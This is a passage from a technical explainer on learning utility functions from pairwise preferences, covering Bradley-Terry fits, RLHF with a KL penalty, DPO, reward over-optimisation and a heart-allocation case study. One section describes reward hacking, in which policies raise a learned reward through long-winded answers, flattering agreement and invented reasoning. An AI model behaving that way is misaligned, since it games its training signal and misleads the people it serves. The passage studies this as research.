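A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over utilities instead of a single best estimate. It starts with a prior, which describes what is plausible before any judgements, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get the posterior. Table 4 uses a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the utility difference. The posterior entries give the most probable value and an approximate standard deviation.

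**Table 4: the fitted difference u(A) − u(B) after ten comparisons**

| | 5–5 | 7–3 for A | 10–0 for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bradley-Terry loss** | 0 | 0.85 | grows without limit |
| **Hinge loss** | anything from −1 to 1 | 1 | anything from 1 upwards |
| **Bayesian posterior** | 0 ± 0.53 | 0.58 ± 0.55 | 1.63 ± 0.65 |

With 100 comparisons split 70–30, the posterior would be 0.81 ± 0.21, close to the Bradley-Terry estimate. The posterior also distinguishes conflicting evidence from missing evidence. It is 0 ± 0.20 after a 50–50 split, but 0 ± 1 before any comparisons. The Bradley-Terry loss can give a difference of 0 in both cases. The drawback is that the posterior takes more computation, because most Bayesian methods in the survey by Wirth and colleagues have to approximate it by drawing many samples.

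People sometimes make mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button, however different the options are. The Bradley-Terry model makes a wrong answer almost impossible when the utility difference d is large, so one mistake can have a big effect on the fit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) therefore assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time. The probability of preferring A becomes 0.9σ(d) + 0.05, which never exceeds 0.95. If A's utility is 5 higher than B's and someone picks B, the gradient of the loss with respect to d is about 0.11 instead of 0.99, because the model attributes the answer mostly to random error.

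### Fitting a cycle

In Table 2, the contradiction is between the majorities themselves, which form a cycle. A Bradley-Terry fit still produces three utilities.

Suppose people compare each pair equally often, and often enough for the observed rates to match the table. The pushes on each option balance when its predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so the fit ranks the options by their number of wins. In each round of three comparisons, one for each pair, A wins 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 times on average, B wins 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 times, and C wins 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 times. A and B have equal totals, so they get the same utility, and the predicted probability that A beats B is 0.5. For A's predicted wins to total 1.1, its predicted probability of beating C must be 0.6, which requires a utility difference of log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. If C's utility is set to 0, A and B each have a fitted utility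 of 0.405.

**Table 5: the Bradley-Terry fit to Table 2**

| | Actual rate | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|
| **A over B** | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| **B over C** | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| **C over A** | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The fit is wrong by 20 percentage points on every pair. For example, it predicts that A beats C 60% of the time, when C beats A 60% of the time. The average loss per comparison is 0.680, barely better than the 0.693 from giving all three responses the same utility. A pairwise model that learned the table exactly would have a loss of 0.595. The hinge loss doesn't help either. It gives A and B the same utility of 1, and C a utility of 0, so A and B are still tied.

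The result also depends on how often people compare each pair. If they compare A with C ten times as often as the other pairs, the utilities become about −0.29 for A, 0.06 for B and 0 for C. A drops from joint first to last, although nobody's preferences have changed. With consistent preferences like those in Table 1, extra comparisons of one pair would only make the estimates more precise. A developer can't detect the problem from the fitted scores alone and has to compare the predicted rates with the observed ones, which takes many judgements of the same pairs.

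### What the comparisons leave open

Even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the comparisons determine the utilities only up to an additive constant. For language models, this constant can differ for every prompt, because people normally compare responses to the same prompt. So if a response to one prompt scores 3 and a response to another scores 1, we can't conclude from the comparisons that the first response is better. Christiano and colleagues dealt with the undetermined constant by shifting their learned rewards to an average of zero.

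The scale comes entirely from the assumption about noise. The Thurstone-Mosteller model assumes normally distributed noise. If that noise has a standard deviation of 1, a 73% preference corresponds to a utility difference of 0.61, compared with 1 in the logistic model. The relative sizes of the differences can change too. A 99% preference corresponds to a utility difference 4.6 times as large as a 73% preference in the logistic model, but only 3.8 times as large in the normal one. The two models are very hard to distinguish using a data set with few judgements per pair.

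Without noise, the comparisons would show only the order of the outcomes, which is not enough to choose between gambles. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that if people judge outcomes by total reward and never make mistakes, even unlimited comparisons may not reveal the best policy.

### How many comparisons a linear utility needs

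Most theory on this question assumes a linear utility function, u(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x). The features φ are known properties of an option, such as the accuracy and politeness of a response, and the learner must find the weights w. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) treat predicting new comparisons and recovering the weights as separate goals.

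If people make no mistakes, predicting their judgements is fairly easy. The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of features, and halving the prediction error roughly doubles it. But recovering the weights can be impossible even with unlimited data. Suppose that in every pair, one response is both more accurate and more polite than the other. Any positive weights predict the same winner, so the judgements don't show how much accuracy matters compared with politeness.

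Bradley-Terry noise can solve this problem, because the rate at which the better response wins depends on the size of its lead in utility. Ge and colleagues cite a result by Zhu and colleagues that, with this noise, the error in the weights shrinks in proportion to the square root of m/n, where m is the number of features and n the number of comparisons. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The result requires pairs that vary enough in all their features. If people's mistakes don't follow the logistic curve, the learned model will misestimate the size of the lead and get the weights wrong.

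Noise also makes some prediction problems harder. If the pairs are nearly tied, the answers are nearly random. Ge and colleagues show that without some restriction on the pairs, the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

A learner that can choose its own questions needs far fewer of them. If the answers are perfect, it can pick each pair so that the answer rules out about half of the remaining values for one weight. Halving the error then takes only about one extra question per weight, instead of the four times as much data needed when the learner can't choose. If the answers are noisy, the learner repeats each question and takes the majority answer. The learner must be able to construct options with almost any combination of features, which is much easier for points in a mathematical space than for written responses.

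### What the number means for a trajectory

A response to a prompt is a single action, so one number can serve as its score. A trajectory has many steps, and the survey by Wirth and colleagues groups utility functions by what they score.

| The number is a… | What gets a score | Who works out which steps mattered |
|---|---|---|
| **Return** | The whole trajectory | Nobody |
| **Reward** | Each action in each state, with the scores summed over the trajectory | The learner |
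| **Long-run value** | Each state, assuming the best behaviour from then on | The human |

A return is the simplest to fit, but the learner has to describe whole trajectories by a small number of features. One early method grouped similar states and used the share of time that a trajectory spent in each group. With long-run values, the learner can easily choose an action by taking the one with the best expected next state, but it needs to know the transition probabilities. The values also don't carry over to a task where different behaviour is best. Most later work fits rewards, which work with ordinary reinforcement learning and can stay the same when the transitions change. For a language model that gives one response and then stops, the return, long-run value and reward are all the same number.

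Fitting rewards to comparisons of trajectories raises the problem of credit assignment, which is to work out which steps made one trajectory better than another. The Bradley-Terry model handles this by comparing sums:

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = σ(Σ U(s, a) over τ₁ − Σ U(s, a) over τ₂)

Every step contributes to the sum in the same way, so each step in the winning trajectory gets the same push up, and each step in the losing one gets the same push down. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner steers round a vase in both trajectories, then picks up dirt in one and stands still in the other. The human prefers the one where it picks up dirt. If all utilities start at 0, picking up dirt gets a push of +0.5 and standing still gets −0.5. Steering round the vase gets both pushes, which cancel, so its utility doesn't change.

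If the robot had knocked over the vase in the losing trajectory, the learner could not determine whether the human cared about the vase or the dirt. Steering round the vase and picking up dirt would both get +0.5. Another comparison, such as a broken vase and a clean floor against an intact vase and a dirty floor, would show which matters more. Because the sum spreads credit evenly within one comparison, the learner needs other comparisons to correct mistakes in credit assignment.

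### When steps do not add up

Summing rewards assumes that the value of a step depends only on the current state and action, not on how that state was reached. Wirth and colleagues warn that this Markov assumption can easily fail if the human knows more about the situation than the state contains.

For example, suppose a cleaning robot has time for two rounds, and the human prefers one round in the kitchen and one in the bedroom to two rounds in the same room. If the state doesn't include which rooms are already clean, each room has one fixed utility. Preferring one round in each room to two in the kitchen requires U(kitchen) + U(bedroom) > 2U(kitchen), so the bedroom must have the higher utility. By the same reasoning, preferring it to two rounds in the bedroom requires the kitchen to have the higher utility. No pair of utilities satisfies both conditions, even though the human's preferences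 are consistent.

Adding a record of which rooms are clean to the state solves the problem, since the second round in the kitchen then counts as a different step from the first. Christiano and colleagues did something similar in video games. A single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so their network calculated each reward from the last four frames. They suggested using a network with a memory for cases where the whole history might matter.

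### Backflips and Atari games

The 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues showed that this approach could work with large neural networks. Earlier experiments had mostly used small problems or features designed by hand. The new system ran three processes at the same time:

1. A policy acted in the environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusted it to collect more of the predicted reward.
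2. The program took pairs of short clips from the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked a person which was better.
3. A neural network adjusted its predicted rewards to fit all the comparisons so far.

People could also call two clips equally good, which gave the pair a label of 0.5, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the program left the pair out. This separates indifference from incomparability, although the learner gets no information from the incomparable pairs.

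The researchers first tested tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the learner and used only to measure its success. In eight simulated robotics tasks, learning from 700 human comparisons per task worked nearly as well as reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that knew the true reward, the learner did slightly better than it did with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave more guidance during the task.

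The seven Atari games took 5,500 human comparisons each, and the results were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, training on human comparisons beat training the same algorithm on the true reward, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, the learner trained on human comparisons did not get past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. Each task had only one run with human comparisons, so some of the differences between games may be due to luck.

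The system also learned behaviour for which nobody had written a reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, and their evidence of success is videos of the robot.

In the robotics tasks, fitting the utility function to comparisons worked much better than fitting it to the true total reward of each clip, even though the totals contain more information. This is probably because the totals varied widely in size, which made them hard to predict. In the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

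Another test collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The policy then reached situations that the early clips had not covered, where the predicted rewards were unreliable. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies.

The program tried to ask more useful questions by choosing pairs on which several separately trained networks disagreed, which is a rough measure of uncertainty. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. So the advantage that Ge and colleagues prove for well-chosen questions isn't guaranteed for neural networks with such rough measures.

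A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined comparisons with expert demonstrations. In seven of nine games, the resulting system beat a learner that only imitated the demonstrations, and it played better than humans in two.

### Summed reward or regret

Summing rewards in the Bradley-Terry model also assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards collected during it, and not by where it ends. Knox and colleagues doubt this. Suppose a van receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its destination. One clip shows the van taking two steps towards the destination, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the model predicts that people will choose each one half the time.

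The alternative is that people judge by regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Write V*(s) for the highest total reward that can still be collected from state s. When the environment involves no chance, the regret of a clip is

regret = V*(start) − (summed reward + V*(end))

The clip towards the destination has a regret of 0. The other has a regret of 4, because it wastes two steps and two more are needed to undo them. If the probability of a choice is the logistic function of the difference in regret, people should prefer the clip towards the destination 98% of the time.

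To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They learned to steer a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step usually cost $1 or $2. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

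Regret predicted the comparisons held back for testing better than summed reward did, but neither predicted individual choices well. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, where random guessing gives 0.69. The regret model typically gave a probability of about 57% to the choice a person made, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing.

The researchers also fitted rewards under both assumptions, regret and summed reward, and calculated the best policy for each. With about 180 or more comparisons, both methods always produced nearly optimal policies. With about 90 or fewer, the regret assumption did so more often. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help summed reward. Without that batch, the summed-reward policy was worse than moving at random.

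However, the participants had practised the task and knew exactly what everything was worth, which makes it easier to recognise a wasted step. Someone comparing two clips of an unfamiliar robot may have little idea of the best possible behaviour, and so may rely more on what happens in the clips.

Summed reward also causes a problem when trajectories can end at different times. Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the comparison of two clips of equal length, so the learner can't determine this constant. In the van example, adding 2 changes the reward per step from -1 to 1, and the best policy is then never to reach the destination. Christiano and colleagues removed variable endings from their tasks, though they did so because the time at which an episode ends can reveal what the task is.

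### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Methods based on summed reward have worked well, which is surprising if people judge by regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation based on the optimal advantage. An action's optimal advantage is the long-run reward from taking it minus the long-run reward from taking the best action, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for all others. The regret of a clip is the negative of the sum of its actions' advantages. A learner that assumes people compare summed reward, but is trained on judgements based on regret, will therefore learn the advantage of each action, even if its designers call the result a reward.

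If the advantage function is exact, the mistake does not change which policies are optimal. The best action scores 0 in every state, so the highest possible total is also 0, and a policy reaches it only by always taking a best action. Learning can even be faster, because each score already includes the action's long-run consequences.

Errors in the fit can do more damage when the policy maximises the total of the learned scores. If the scores around some loop add up to slightly more than 0, the policy will go round the loop for ever instead of finishing the task. If every loop has a negative total, the policy will try to end the task, even when it should keep going. Choosing the action with the highest score in each state, without adding up scores, avoids both problems.

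Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the scores in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. The results differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total predicted which way did better. Including clips that continue after the end of the task, where nothing happens, pushed the best score in each state closer to 0 and reduced the problem. A program that judged by regret made all the comparisons, so the experiment shows what happens if people judge this way. The evidence that they do comes from the earlier study.

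The distinction also changes what a language model's scores mean in a conversation. Developers fit a score to comparisons of single responses, then train the model to give high-scoring responses without adding up scores over later turns. If the score is a reward, this training ignores what happens after the response. If it is an advantage, it already includes the response's effect on the rest of the conversation, so choosing the highest-scoring response is correct. The training program is the same in both cases, and the difference lies in what the annotators considered. An annotator who prefers a clarifying question to a quick guess, because it will lead to a better answer later, is judging by something like regret. If annotators instead prefer the guess because it looks more helpful on the screen, a model trained on their judgements will learn to guess.

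## Optimising a policy against a fitted utility function

A fitted utility function u gives every policy a number as well as every option. The number is the policy's expected utility, which is the average utility of what the policy produces:

J(π) = Σ P(τ | π) × u(τ)

The sum runs over all trajectories, or over all responses if the policy is a language model. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, distinguishes estimating a given policy's expected return from finding the policy with the highest expected return. The usual reinforcement learning algorithms for both tasks work with u as the reward.

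The learner can also score behaviour that nobody has judged. *DDO-RM* (2026) describes a fitted reward as a signal that a developer can reuse on newly generated responses. Suppose people have made 10,000 comparisons, and training then generates a million new responses. Having people compare the new responses in pairs, with each response shown only once, would take another 500,000 judgements, while the utility function scores them all with no further human input.

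### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues' system kept sampling behaviour, collecting comparisons, refitting the utility function and improving the policy throughout training. Without new comparisons, the policy could end up playing endless rallies in Pong.

Improving the policy needs no human input. In the simplest method, the learner samples responses, scores them, and makes those that score above the policy's average more likely and the others less likely. For example, if a policy gives the responses A, B and C a third of the time each, and their utilities are 2, 1 and 0, the average is 1. One step of gradient ascent, with a step size of 1, changes the probabilities to 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 and raises the expected utility from 1 to 1.22. With enough steps, the policy would almost always give A.

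*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes a standard pipeline for language models that goes through these steps once, after training the model to imitate good responses. The resulting model becomes the reference policy. The developer then improves it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much one update can change the policy.

### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

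The developer does not maximise expected utility alone. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

maximise J(π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π puts more probability on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. β sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence. Table 6 compares three policies when the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often, their utilities are 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1.

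**Table 6: expected utility and penalty**

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Expected utility | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 (the reference policy) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.58 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

Always giving A is worse than not training at all, because the penalty outweighs the gain in utility. No policy does better than the one in the last row, which comes from a general formula:

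π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(u(y) / β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(u(y) / β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this solution as the reference policy "tilted by exponentiated reward". To see why it is the best policy, solve the formula for u(y) and put the result into the objective. The total for any policy π then becomes

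β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

Only the second term depends on π. It is 0 if π is π\* and negative otherwise. In the example, Z is (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) / 3 = 3.70, and its logarithm is the 1.31 in the table.

### How the size of the differences shapes the policy

**Table 7: the best policy under the penalised objective**

| Utilities of A, B and C | Reference policy | β | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
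| 2, 1, 0 | equal | 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | equal | 1 | 0.49, 0.44, 0.07 |
| 2, 1, 0 | equal | 5 | 0.40, 0.33, 0.27 |
| 2, 1, 0 | equal | 0.1 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 1 | 0.34, 0.38, 0.28 |

Raising B's utility from 1 to 1.9 leaves the order of the responses unchanged but almost doubles how often the policy gives B. The gaps between utilities matter here, as they did for choosing between gambles, because the best policy is random even though each response is a certain outcome.

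In the first row, the policy gives A 2.7 times as often as B. If the utilities come from a Bradley-Terry fit, 2.7 is also the odds with which people prefer A to B. The two match because β is 1 and the reference policy is uniform. With β at 0.1, the policy gives A about 22,000 times as often as B, although 27% of judgements favour B. As β approaches 0, the policy depends only on which response has the highest utility. Raheja and Pochhi, citing Xiao and colleagues, call this preference collapse, because responses that a minority prefers disappear.

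The constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt does not affect the final policy. Adding 5 to the utility of every response to a prompt multiplies both exp(u(y) / β) and Z by the same factor, so the factor cancels. Multiplying every utility by 10 does change the policy, just as dividing β by 10 would. The assumed noise in the comparisons sets the scale of the fitted utilities, so a developer who changes that assumption also changes the final policy unless they adjust β to match.

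In the last row of Table 7, the best policy gives B more often than A, although A has the higher utility. This is because the reference policy gives B three times as often as A, and A's utility advantage of 1 increases its probability relative to B's by a factor of only 2.7.

A language model has too many possible responses to compute Z, so the formula can't be applied directly. PPO approximates the solution by sampling responses and scoring each one as u(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), which falls as the policy makes the response more likely. Under the best policy, every response has the same score, so shifting probability between responses can't improve the policy.

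### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula in 2023 to avoid reinforcement learning altogether. Solving it for the utility gives

u(y) = β log(π\*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the learner compares two of them:

u(A) − u(B) = β log(π\*(A) / π_ref(A)) − β log(π\*(B) / π_ref(B))

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry loss and replaces the unknown best policy π\* with the policy π that the developer is training:

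loss(π) = −Σ log σ(β log(π(winner) / π_ref(winner)) − β log(π(loser) / π_ref(loser)))

The learner can compute every term from the two policies. It reduces the loss by gradient descent on the existing comparisons, which makes the winner of each comparison more likely relative to the loser. Training doesn't need new responses or a separate scoring network. It also takes less memory, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

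DPO fits a utility function implicitly, although it is often described as skipping that step. The quantity β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) assigns a number to each individual response, so it is a utility function under the definition used here. Anyone with both policies can use it to score new responses. DPO also keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so it can't represent cyclic preferences. The Bradley-Terry fit to the cyclic preferences in Table 2 gave A and B a utility of 0.405 and C a utility of 0. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, DPO trained on the same comparisons gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, the same as the two-stage method.

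### Where DPO and the two-stage method part ways

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that DPO and the two-stage method reach the same value when data are unlimited and the utility and policy networks can both represent the right solution. If only the utility network is too limited to do so, DPO can still find the best policy, but the two-stage method may not.

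With limited data, fitting a utility function first can work better than DPO. Suppose a response has 1,000 features and only 10 of them affect its utility. Fitting a utility function can take advantage of this sparsity, so that its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 10 × log(1,000) / n, where n is the number of comparisons. DPO's error shrinks no faster than 1,000 / n. Ignoring constant factors, DPO needs about 14 times as many comparisons.

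DPO and the two-stage method also differ in how they treat responses outside the data. Suppose the possible responses are A, B and C, and people compare only A and B, preferring A 73% of the time. With a uniform reference policy and β at 1, any policy that gives A 2.7 times as often as B minimises DPO's loss. Probabilities of 73%, 27% and 0% for A, B and C meet this condition, as do 7.3%, 2.7% and 90%, which make C the usual response although nobody has judged it. A separate utility network would give C a score based on its resemblance to other responses, and the formula would then fix its probability. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* states more generally that DPO's solutions include all those of the two-stage method and can include others.

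Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues on the data needed to guarantee finding the best policy. Methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons, such as DPO, need data on the responses of every policy they might consider, while reinforcement learning that generates its own responses needs data only on the best policy's responses. Developers can reduce DPO's disadvantage by repeating it with new comparisons of the latest policy's responses in each round.

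*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two methods have the same objective only if the best policy gives the preferred response more often than the alternative. The last row of Table 7 violates this condition. But the derivation of DPO never uses it, and with enough comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model, both methods reach the result in that row. Yang and colleagues accept that the two-stage method can favour the worse response in such cases. Their argument about training is more convincing. DPO's updates on a pair shrink as the policy moves away from the reference policy, whether or not the preferred response has become the more likely one. Training can therefore slow down while the policy still favours the rejected response. They propose a constraint that pushes the policy to make the preferred response more likely than the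 rejected one.

Direct tests of the resulting policies are hard to interpret. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* reports a test on HH-RLHF, a public set of dialogue comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's response in 42% of cases and the DPO model's in 30%, with 28% ties. This result favours PPO, but it comes from one data set, with a language model as the judge.

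### How well implicit and explicit utilities generalise

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared implicit and explicit utility functions themselves. They trained one of each from each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same comparisons and Bradley-Terry loss. The explicit function calculates a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, while the implicit function uses the log ratio from DPO.

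**Table 8: share of new comparisons predicted correctly**

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | More of the same | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | More of the same | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
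| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit utilities did better when the wording changed, while the implicit ones did better when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code. After training on mathematics, neither kind did much better in other areas than guessing, which would give 50%.

Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness of implicit utilities to their dependence on exact words. Two sentences with the same meaning usually have similar internal representations, so training that raises the explicit score of one tends to raise the score of the other. But the log ratio depends on the probability of each word, and making one sentence more likely can make a paraphrase less likely.

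In a small experiment, researchers trained explicit and implicit utility functions to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed, using four handwritten responses of each type. Both learned to rank these perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses, the explicit utilities still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly.

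A rival explanation is that an implicit utility is harder to learn, because the same network must also learn to produce good responses. Razin and colleagues tested this on the task of finding a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start, where a solution is easier to check than to find. The implicit utility identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, and the explicit one did so in 98.0%. The model behind the implicit utility never produced a correct route, so a model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to produce them.

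*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well utility functions handle diverse preferences, also reports a lower score for an implicit utility function than for several explicit ones. The implicit utility of Tulu 3, a released DPO model, averaged 55.4, while the explicit ones scored between 61.9 and 70.0. But different teams trained these models on different data, so the gap may have little to do with how the models calculate their scores.

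Training recipes published in 2025 document both routes. The *Qwen3 Technical Report*, from Alibaba, describes fitting a reward model to human preference data and using its scores in reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI's recipe for Olmo 3 uses DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

Every fitted utility function has errors, so choosing the options with the highest scores tends to select ones whose utility is overestimated. Suppose 100 responses all have a true utility of 0, and their fitted scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 2.5, all of it error. If the true utilities also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be about 3.5, and half of it will be error.

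In this example, searching through more responses still raises true utility, though by less than it raises the scores. True utility falls only if the errors get worse as the policy moves away from the data. For example, if longer responses usually won the comparisons, the fitted utility may keep rising with length well beyond the point where people would lose patience. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists long-winded answers, flattering agreement and invented reasoning among the ways policies raise the fitted score while lowering true quality.

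Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2023. They used a fixed reward model in place of human judges, so that they could know the true utility of any response. They trained other reward models on its labels, then optimised responses against the learned scores. True utility at first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, but fell beyond a certain point, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias recount in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026).

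Aouad and colleagues asked how this depends on the number of comparisons. Their theory treats optimisation as choosing the best item from a list. If true utilities are normally distributed, the best of N responses is on average about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, and always choosing it produces a KL divergence of roughly log N, so a divergence of K can raise utility by about √(2K) standard deviations. But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in this model the learner knows nothing about the others, so the gain can't exceed roughly √(2 log 2M), however far the policy moves. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase.

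In the experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters provided up to 300,000 comparisons, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. The researchers then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and used the learned scores to choose among them. The highest true utility they could reach grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This relationship explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest model, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%, so extra comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns.

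The exact shape of the curve is less certain. For the smallest model, log M fitted almost as well as the square root of log M, and slightly better than it when the researchers added noise to the judgements. No humans took part, and the researchers selected or reweighted responses from the reference policy instead of training a new one.

DPO can also over-optimise, even though it has no separate utility network. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports over-optimisation in methods of this type even before training has finished its first pass through the comparisons.

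*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that penalising the policy for diverging from the reference policy helps. Training stayed stable with this penalty. With a bonus for varied responses instead, a 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely, while 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models did not immediately collapse at similar divergences. A divergence that is safe for one model may therefore be too large for another, which complicates any rule based only on the number of comparisons.

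### Allocating donor hearts

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) fitted a utility function to people's comparisons and then optimised a policy against it. Earlier researchers studying organ allocation often asked people which of two patients should come first. Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked people to compare the overall results of two allocation systems, and used optimisation to work out which patients to choose.

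Each option listed six outcomes, such as the life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and the distance a heart travels. In one pair, the second system gained 10.4 life years per donor, compared with 9.7 for the first, and had better survival on the waiting list. However, it gave transplants to fewer patients, including fewer from disadvantaged communities. People could also answer that a pair was too close to call.

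The utility function is a weighted sum of the six outcomes, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This linear form determines the size of the differences in utility, whereas the Bradley-Terry model infers it from inconsistency in people's answers. Each answer rules out the weights that would have led to the opposite choice. The algorithm asks up to 30 questions to narrow down the remaining weights, then searches a large list of candidates for the best match. In simulations with noisy answers, it had 30% less error than the method of Ge and colleagues.

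Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the survey, answering about 40 questions each. The researchers then tested each person's fitted utility on ten further pairs. It predicted 76% of the answers, or 80% when pairs that were too close to call were excluded. Language models that also read people's explanations of their choices did no better. Averaged across the 26 people, the weights were 0.37 for life years, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list and 0.04 for distance.

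To turn these weights into a policy, they calculated the best allocation for January to March 2019, knowing in advance which donors and patients would appear. They then trained a neural network to imitate those decisions without that knowledge, and tested it on April to December.

**Table 9: simulated results for April to December 2019**

| | Current practice | Most life years first | New policy | Best with hindsight |
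|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Life years gained per donor** | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| **One-year survival on the waiting list** | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| **Transplant within a year** | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| **Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities** | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| **Transplant rate, biologically hard to match** | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| **Miles per donor heart** | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
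| **Utility** | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| **Competitive ratio** | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The competitive ratio is a policy's utility divided by the utility of the best allocation in hindsight. The new policy scored 0.95, compared with 0.66 for current practice. But a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years scored 0.92 without using the survey. The other weights mainly raised the transplant rate for disadvantaged patients.

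The patients and donors came from real American records, but the allocations under the new policy and their consequences were simulated, and the life years are projections. A policy that favours patients with high projected gains will tend to pick patients whose gains are overestimated, so the real gain over current practice would probably be smaller than the gain in the table.

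## Choosing policies from a preference relation without numbers

A utility function gave each heart-allocation policy a single number, which made the policies easy to compare. A preference relation only compares outcomes, such as two finished trajectories, whereas a policy produces a probability distribution over trajectories. Ordinary reinforcement learning would average the trajectories' rewards, but a preference relation provides no numbers to average. The learner therefore needs a rule that extends preferences between outcomes to preferences between probability distributions over outcomes.

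### Three rules for comparing distributions

The strictest rule is dominance. One policy dominates another if every trajectory it can produce is better than every trajectory the other can produce. If neither the policies nor the environment involve chance, each policy produces one trajectory from a given starting state, and the policy whose trajectory the human prefers dominates. With chance, the rule hardly ever applies, because a policy that is still learning usually tries every action now and then. Competing policies can then all produce both good and bad trajectories, so none dominates another.

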